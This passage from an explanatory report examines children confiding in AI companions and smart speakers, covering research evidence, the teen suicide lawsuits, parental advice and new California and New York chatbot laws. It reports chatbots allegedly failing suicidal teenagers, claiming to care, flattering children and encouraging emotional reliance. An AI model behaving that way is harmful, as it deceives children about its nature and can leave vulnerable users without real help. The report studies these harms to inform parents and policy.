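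Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts relevant to teenagers. Some users wrote that AI companions comforted them and let them rehearse relationships. Others described companions taking the place of people or disrupting school. Even users who knew the companion was artificial could feel guilt, grief or a sense of obligation towards it. This suggests that reminding a teenager that she is talking to a machine may not be enough to stop her becoming attached. But people post about unusually good or bad experiences, so the posts can't show how common either kind is.

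### A friend who never minds

Besides loneliness, another possible harm is that children who get used to a friendship with AI that requires nothing of them will be worse at friendship with people.

Constantinescu, Uszkai and colleagues (2022), in *Children-Robot Friendship, Moral Agency, and Aristotelian Virtue Development*, set out both sides of this argument as it applies to robots. They describe the philosopher Shannon Vallor's worry about "moral deskilling", the loss of abilities such as patience through lack of practice. Children learn these abilities by watching people who have them, practising them many times, and finding out when they get it wrong. A girl whose friend stops speaking to her for telling a secret learns something about secrets that she wouldn't learn from a chatbot that forgives everything at once.

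It may also be easier to be cruel to a machine because it doesn't object, as children found when they teased Curio's talking toys. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that cruelty to a robot can reveal or strengthen a bad character, but that kindness to one isn't real virtue because nobody benefits.

Confiding in another person usually brings benefits, and it tends to go both ways. For example, one girl might admit that she is scared of the swimming test, and the other might say that she is too. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* reports that Zhang and Zhao think the absence of this exchange may help explain why confiding in a chatbot is associated with lower well-being. Zhang compares AI companionship to a "social snack" that eases loneliness but lacks the ingredients of a proper meal.

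#### Imaginary friends, pets and diaries

Children have always confided in things that can't confide back, and most grow up able to make friends. Aristotle distinguished friendships based on usefulness, pleasure and good character, and thought only the last kind complete. A robot can't offer that kind of friendship. Constantinescu and colleagues argue that this standard makes sense for adults but is too demanding for children, who are still learning to be friends and learn through play. Children practise affection and work out what is fair with imaginary companions and toys they treat as people, and a robot could give them similar practice.

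The comparison is partly right, but imaginary friends, dogs and diaries each differ from a chatbot in an important way. A girl makes up both sides of a conversation with an imaginary friend, while a company's software writes the chatbot's side. A dog can't answer, but it needs a walk even when she would rather stay in bed, and it growls if she pulls its tail. A diary can't tell her she is right, as a chatbot can.

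Constantinescu and colleagues also attach conditions to their defence. They say designers should not present the robot as equal to a human companion, for instance by having it return a child's affection like a true friend. A chatbot that claims to care does not meet this condition, so their argument supports a talking toy that is presented as a toy much better than it supports an AI companion.

#### What the evidence can settle

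The Canadian trial compared a chatbot directly with a diary, though only among students, and the two did equally well. Constantinescu and colleagues cite research in which robots kept young hospital patients company and eased their loneliness. A child in hospital is already cut off from her friends, so the robot replaces little contact with them. Other researchers found that robots helped autistic children learn some social rules, perhaps because a robot is more predictable and less stressful than a person.

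The deskilling argument is harder to test because it makes two claims. The first is that children miss practice with people or pick up bad habits from the chatbot, and the second is that this harms their friendships. The Character.AI study is weakly consistent with the first claim, in adults. The trials and year-long studies measured outcomes such as loneliness and well-being, but none tested whether people had become worse at apologising or waiting their turn. They could therefore miss cases where a chatbot leaves a child content but makes her a more demanding friend.

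There is also some evidence for the opposite effect. About four in ten of the young AI users in Common Sense Media's March 2026 survey had practised conversations or social skills with it, but nobody checked whether the practice helped. The deskilling argument does not account for girls who rehearse an apology with a chatbot and then make it to a friend, though some may rehearse without ever apologising.

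### Deaths and lawsuits

Several families have sued AI companies after a teenager's suicide. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in 2024 over the death of her son Sewell Setzer, aged 14, who had become deeply attached to one of its characters. In 2025 the parents of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old girl from Colorado, sued the same company, alleging that she had told a chatbot about her suicidal thoughts and that it did not get her help. The parents of Adam Raine, aged 16, sued OpenAI that year over his conversations with ChatGPT, and OpenAI denied responsibility for his death. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle several of the suits against them, including Garcia's, but a settlement does not establish whether a chatbot caused a death.

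These cases are a serious reason for concern because they allege that chatbots failed children when failure could do the most harm, but they can't show how often this happens. Khazanah Research Institute has compiled incidents involving AI companions, but even a complete list couldn't show how common such failures are without a count of the suicidal young people who talked to a chatbot and came to no harm. Some of them may have benefited from talking to it. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* suggests that companions may be a lifeline for some students in acute distress.

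Confiding in AI could also severely harm a very few children even if its average effect is near zero. If one user in 100,000 were severely harmed, a trial with 981 people would have about a 1% chance of including such a person. The trials therefore can't rule out rare but severe harm.

### What is known about ages 5 to 13?

None of the trials or year-long studies described here included anyone in the Girl Scouts survey's age range, and the youngest people in Gallup's survey were 15. For ages 5 to 13, there is evidence that lonely children aged 9 and up are more likely to confide in AI, and that anxious children aged 11 and up like a chatbot that claims to care. Neither result shows whether confiding in AI helps or harms them.

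Most use at these ages is probably too light to have a large effect. *AI Social Companions and Youth*, a March 2026 guide for parents from Children and Screens, cites research in which 20% of preteens and 9% of children aged 8 and 9 used chatbots. In the same guide, Michael Robb, Common Sense Media's head of research, says that most children and teenagers use AI companions for entertainment or out of curiosity. A 7-year-old who tells a smart speaker that she is sad and hears a song in response loses very little, especially if her father is in the room.

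Two things could make the effects larger for children than for adults. Younger children are more likely to believe that a device has feelings, and in the Replika trial the people who saw the app as more human reported more effects from it. Buhrmester and Furman also found that girls learn to confide in friends during these years. An adult who confides in a chatbot already knows how to tell a friend something difficult, but a girl of 11 may still be learning, and she might get less practice if confiding in the chatbot is always easier.

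That worry is reasonable, but there is no direct evidence for it. Constantinescu and colleagues noted in 2022 that long-term studies of children and robots were lacking, partly because the robots of the time were not designed to hold a child's interest for more than a few months. They also said ethics committees might object to large studies of such new technology. A study that gave lonely 9-year-olds an AI companion for a year would surely face objections.

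A study that took AI away would be easier to justify. Researchers could recruit families whose children already talk to a chatbot, pick half at random to stop for a month, and ask parents, teachers and the children themselves how often the children saw friends and how they got on. Many children might agree, since most young AI users told Common Sense Media they could easily manage a month without AI.

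## What can parents, companies and lawmakers do?

There are no trials on children under 13, so parents have to decide what to do about AI using weaker evidence. Girl Scouts of the USA published five pieces of advice for parents with its survey but cited no research for any of it. Some of the advice is better supported by evidence than the rest.

### Keep talking

Parents can start by asking girls how they use AI, what they like about it and when they go to it for help, and then keep asking. The best reason to ask is that children rarely mention it when they have asked a chatbot for advice or seen something unsuitable from one.

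Research on television and games gives the advice modest support. In 2016 Collier and colleagues pooled 57 studies of how parents handle media. Children whose parents discussed media with them tended to have slightly fewer problems, such as aggression. Those discussions may not explain the whole difference, because parents who talk with their children about television probably talk with them about other things too.

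How a parent asks about AI may matter as much as how often. A girl who talks to AI about things she keeps from her mother could feel checked up on when her mother asks about it. Children and Screens advises parents to share their own experiences first, then let children describe theirs without judging them. A father who tells his daughter that a chatbot gave him a terrible recipe is more likely to hear about her own experiences with AI.

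### "A tool, not a trusted friend"

The second piece of advice is to explain that AI can feel personal but has no real emotions or accountability. Van Straten, Peter and colleagues (2020) tested a very similar explanation in *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities*. They had 144 children aged 8 and 9 interact with Nao, the small humanoid robot, and told some of them that it lacked abilities such as emotion and self-awareness. Those children saw the robot as less human and trusted it less, but felt just as close to it as the others did.

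The explanation changed what children believed without reducing their affection. That is a fairly good result for parents, because trust is what leads a girl to tell a device her secrets or follow its bad advice. Earlier research had suggested that telling children a robot is a machine made no difference. Telling a girl "it can't be sad when you leave" may therefore work better than telling her "it's only a machine".

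In experiments by Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi and by Kim, Xie and Yang, children were also less drawn to a robot described as having no abilities and a chatbot that denied having feelings. These encounters were all brief, and nobody contradicted the explanation. At home, a mother may explain once that the chatbot has no feelings, but the chatbot may then tell her daughter "I care" every evening. Disclaimers don't appear to help children under about 7 understand a chatbot's limits, and some teenagers grieve for a companion they know is artificial. The advice probably works best for children between those ages, and only if the product doesn't undo it.

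### Teach checking

Lessons can improve how teenagers judge information online. In a 2022 study of 499 high school students, Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues tested six 50-minute lessons in "lateral reading", or leaving an unfamiliar website to read about it elsewhere. Students who had the lessons became better at judging credibility than those in ordinary classes.

Those students were older than the girls in the survey, and they were judging websites. A chatbot's answer often has no author or publisher to look up, but a child can still check the fact elsewhere. Teaching her to do that is a better goal than teaching her to recognise AI's work, which Langer and colleagues found hard even for adults. It is much less clear whether such lessons would help a 9-year-old judge a chatbot's advice more wisely.

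Checking what a chatbot says also works better for facts than for feelings. A girl can look up whether octopuses have three hearts, but if a chatbot tells her that her best friend is jealous of her, she would have to ask the friend to find out.

### Make time offline, and learn together

The case for spending time with people is generally strong, but in the Canadian texting trial, the researchers provided the student to text with. Advice to "prioritize friendships" is little help to a girl who has nobody to sit with, unless a parent does something practical, such as inviting a classmate over.

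Cutting a girl's screen time is a crude measure, because an hour spent inventing dragon stories with a chatbot may be less worrying than ten minutes spent asking it whether everyone hates her.

The last suggestion, to explore AI alongside a child, suits the many parents who don't feel equipped to teach the subject. They can ask a smart speaker what the family had for breakfast and see whether it says it doesn't know. If children learn a machine's limits partly by running into them, parents can create chances for that to happen. Young children may also welcome the company, as many of those who told stories with Fluffo did.

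### What do professional associations advise?

The American Psychological Association issued a health advisory on AI and adolescents in June 2025. The association asked developers to build in healthy boundaries around simulated relationships, and schools to teach AI literacy. It counts adolescence as starting at 10, so this advisory doesn't cover the younger half of the girls surveyed. In a second advisory, in November 2025, the association warned that chatbots and wellness apps should not replace qualified mental health care and called for specific safeguards for young people.

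The American Academy of Pediatrics gives parents questions to ask about any kind of media, under five headings: child, content, calm, crowding out and communication. The "calm" questions fit the survey best. They cover how a child settles herself when she is upset and whether she has ways to do it without a screen. A girl who sometimes turns to ChatGPT after a bad day and sometimes goes out on her bike is less worrying than one who has only the chatbot.

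Children and Screens gives stricter advice in its March 2026 guide, which repeats the "tool not a friend" message but also tells parents to consider prohibiting AI companions and not to rely on parental controls. The psychologist Anne Maheux says in the guide that 41% of the leading social AI products children use are marketed for companionship. The Girl Scouts don't mention bans or parental controls in their advice, or ask companies to do anything, while both associations expect companies to do much of the work.

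### Age limits and parental controls

Most general chatbots have a minimum age of 13. The survey covered girls aged 5 to 13, so if their ages were evenly spread, eight in nine were too young for an ordinary ChatGPT account.

An age limit can keep a 7-year-old off a website, at least formally, but it doesn't stop her from asking Alexa for a joke. Once a parent has set up a smart speaker, anyone in the room who knows the wake word can use it without opening an account.

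The companies handle children in different ways:

- **Amazon** has a children's mode for Alexa, which a parent turns on. It filters explicit songs and lets parents set time limits and see what a child has been doing.
- **Google** lets children under 13 use Gemini through Family Link, its system of supervised accounts, and parents can switch Gemini off.
- **Apple** offers accounts for under-13s that belong to a family group, and its Screen Time settings can restrict Siri.
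- **OpenAI** has let parents link their accounts to a teenager's since September 2025. They can set quiet hours, switch off memory or voice, and receive an alert if the company detects signs of serious distress.
- **Character.AI** ended open-ended conversations with its characters for under-18s in November 2025.

OpenAI's controls start at age 13. A 10-year-old using ChatGPT has probably either given a false birth date or borrowed her mother's account, and if she borrowed the account, the software may treat her as an adult. Younger girls, whom the age limit is meant to protect, can therefore end up with less protection than a 14-year-old who gave her real age.

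### Federal rules

The age of 13 comes from the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, known as COPPA. It applies to online services aimed at children under 13, and to other services whose operators know they are collecting data from a child under 13. Operators must tell parents what data they collect and get verifiable parental consent before collecting it. To avoid these requirements, many companies exclude children under 13 in their terms of service.

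COPPA covers ordinary voice assistants because a recording of a child's voice counts as personal information. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law, allows a company to turn a child's request into text without parental consent if it uses the recording for nothing else and deletes it promptly. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle charges that it had kept children's Alexa recordings too long and failed to honour parents' requests to delete data. Stricter rules that companies had to follow by April 2026 forbid keeping children's data indefinitely.

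COPPA regulates how companies handle children's data, and almost nothing in it concerns what a device may say to them. A smart speaker could tell a 6-year-old that it loves her and still comply with the law if her parents had agreed to let it record her.

In September 2025, the FTC opened an inquiry into chatbots that act as companions. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Character.AI's owner and Google's parent, to explain how they test for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. Amazon and Apple were not among the seven. Such orders gather information but create no new duties.

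Members of Congress have proposed several bills. The CHATBOT Act, from Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz, would make companies build "family accounts" that let parents control children's use, according to Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026). The SAFE KIDS Act responds to concern about children relying on chatbots for emotional support, Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) reported in June. A third bill, from Senators Kim and Husted, would prohibit AI companion chatbots from having romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

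The Addictive Design Act covers design in the most detail. IANS's *US bill targets addictive AI chatbots* (2026) lists typing bubbles, avatars and the use of personal information from earlier conversations among the features the bill treats as potentially addictive. Newer smart speakers also keep information from earlier conversations, though they have no typing bubbles.

The House passed a package of online safety measures for children in late June (PYMNTS, *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects*, 2026). A Senate committee then advanced four bills of its own, some on chatbots, and several senators called the House package "toothless" (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). At the end of October, Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) still described Congress as doing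 little to regulate AI.

### California's two laws

State legislatures have moved faster. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced in 2026. California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. An operator that knows a user is a minor must disclose that she is talking to AI, remind her at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit material. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts in users of any age.

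The law defines a companion chatbot as one that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. ChatGPT may therefore count, even though OpenAI doesn't sell it as a friend.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) exempts a stand-alone voice assistant if it "does not sustain a relationship across multiple interactions" and does not produce replies likely to stir a user's emotions. An old Echo that sets timers should qualify, but a speaker running Alexa+, which can remember earlier conversations, probably doesn't. If most girls who use voice assistants see them as friends, a lawyer might question whether even the older devices qualify.

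In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much more detailed law, SB 1119. It is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, whose parents sued OpenAI after his suicide. The law keeps the definition and the speaker exemption (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*), but operators must now either establish each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children.

*SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) sets several defaults that only a parent can change. The chatbot's memory of past conversations and its push notifications are off. Each session is limited to one hour, and a child's total use to two hours a day. Few children will notice the daily limit, since young people who used AI in their free time averaged about an hour on the days they used it. They will notice the memory rule more, because each conversation will largely start afresh.

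Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from:

- claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion
- claiming to understand a child because of a special relationship with her
- encouraging her to rely on it for emotional support
- flattering her excessively
- discouraging her from taking breaks or from telling a suitable adult about a health or safety concern.

The friend-like chatbot in Kim, Xie and Yang's experiment, which said "I care", might not comply with this list, but the machine-like version easily would.

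Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reported that operators will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The law's text is more flexible, allowing an operator that faces a credible and imminent threat to either notify a linked parent or connect the child directly to a crisis line. That choice matters to a girl who is afraid of her father. Once an operator knows that a child has seriously harmed herself because of the conversations, it must tell a parent if practicable.

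Adam's Law removes SB 243's special rules for minors when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the replacements don't start until 1 July. For those six months, California seems to require neither the break reminders every three hours nor the rules that replace them. The suicide procedures stay in force throughout.

### New York's ban on friendly features

On 28 October 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that bans 12 kinds of "unsafe" AI chatbot feature for under-18s, including pretending to be a friend (Yanes, 2026, *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state can seek up to $25,000 for each violation.

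The law has no exemption for smart speakers. Its text, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), covers any generative AI system that holds a conversation "via writing or sound" and adapts its replies, which includes Alexa+ and Gemini on a home speaker and a talking toy such as Grem. An older assistant that picks from stock replies doesn't generate anything, so it probably isn't covered. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) A.10379A (Bores)* (2026) objected to an earlier version partly because it included voice assistants, which the group said posed none of the harms of companion chatbots. The Girl Scouts' 65% figure doesn't prove harm, but it suggests that children don't distinguish speakers from companions the way the Business Council does.

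Some of the bans, such as those on encouraging secrecy or promoting self-harm, would be easy to defend to any parent. Others restrict ordinary conversation. A chatbot must not offer personal opinions, even if a child asks. It also must not suggest that it is a character who is human, is alive or has human emotions, which on a plain reading rules out Noel, the chatbot character with low vision, and perhaps Fluffo the panda.

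A chatbot also may not use anything personal that a child told it in an earlier session. If it helps a lonely girl plan to ask a classmate about lunch, it can't ask her the next day how lunch went, even though that question would bring her back to the classmate rather than to the chatbot.

The technology industry group CCIA (2026) complained that an earlier version's ban on simulating "companionship or an interpersonal relationship" was so vague that it could cover customer service bots. The final text exempts customer service bots that can't talk about anything else, and refers to features the attorney general identifies by regulation. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum still told Levy that several categories were broad or undefined, and asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, saying "Great, you got it!" after a correct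 sum is presumably fine, but saying "Great!" ten times in a row might count as flattery.

### Which rules cover a speaker?

The table gives the position in early December 2026. The answers for speakers are readings of the legal texts, which courts could interpret differently.

| Rule | Status | Older speaker with stock replies | Speaker running a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPPA | In force | Covered, for data only | Covered, for data only |
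| California's SB 243 | In force; rules for minors end on 1 January 2027 | Probably exempt | Probably covered if it remembers users |
| California's Adam's Law | Starts on 1 January 2027, with most duties from 1 July | Probably exempt | Probably covered if it remembers users |
| New York's law | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Probably not covered | Covered |

Laws that cover smart speakers may still fail to protect the children who use them. California will rely mainly on the age users enter when they set up a device, which the operating system then passes to apps as an age bracket. This could work well for a girl with her own tablet. But a kitchen speaker is usually linked to an adult's account, so apps would receive the adult's age bracket instead of hers. New York requires companies to check ages by more than one method, at least one of which must not depend on a government identity document,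 according to LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. But its law doesn't specify whether checking the age of the parent who owns the speaker is enough when a 6-year-old is talking. Applying the children's rules to every user would solve the problem, but it would make Alexa less interesting for adults.

### Ban the friend, or make it safer?

Common Sense Media concluded in 2025 that nobody under 18 should use AI companions, and the GUARD Act, introduced in the Senate that October, would ban them for minors. Steve Padilla, the state senator behind both California laws, proposed a four-year moratorium on toys with companion chatbots in January 2026. Supporters of bans argue that safeguards have failed too often to be trusted and that children can do without an artificial friend. They also doubt that parents can monitor how children use these products.

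Opponents of a ban argue that it would take away good uses of chatbots along with bad ones. In October 2025 Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter California bill, because he feared it could amount to a total ban on chatbots for minors. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) argues for parental controls and safeguards against documented harms, and warns against "moral panic". OpenAI said it supported Adam's Law because it kept "continued access to useful AI tools", Lecher reported. In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects even to compulsory family accounts.

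McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reported that technology companies were trying to write state rules that would exempt some of their main products. Bills in several states apply their rules for children only when a company knows a user's age, which one critic in Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* calls a "technical loophole". Google's proposals for federal law, in *A pragmatic approach to AI governance in America*, include disclaimers that chatbots are not sentient. These disclaimers cost companies little, and they help the youngest children least.

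New York's law bans friendly behaviour by chatbots but still lets children use them. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on unsafe chatbot features for minors* (2026) describes the law this way, and the group's founder, Jim Steyer, told Levy it was "the strongest kids' AI safety bill in the country". The two states differ more sharply over how much control parents have, because California lets a parent switch the memory back on and New York does not.

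Parental controls depend on parents using them. Young people whose caregivers hadn't supported them were more likely to use AI for their mental health, and those caregivers are probably also the least likely to use the controls. California's approach is to keep the strict defaults in place if no parent has linked an account. This protects children whose parents aren't involved and still lets other parents change the settings. It seems the better arrangement for features that can be useful, such as memory.

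An outright ban on chatbots claiming to have feelings is easier to justify, because a child loses little if a chatbot helps her without making such claims. The evidence for banning follow-up questions or invented characters is weaker, and these may do some good. Banning young people from chatbots entirely would be hardest on the minority who say they have nobody else to tell, and many of them could get round the ban with a false birth date.

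From July 2027, researchers could use the two states' different rules to test whether children in New York confide in chatbots less than children in California do, and whether they talk to people more. But companies may apply the strictest rules everywhere, which would make this comparison less useful.
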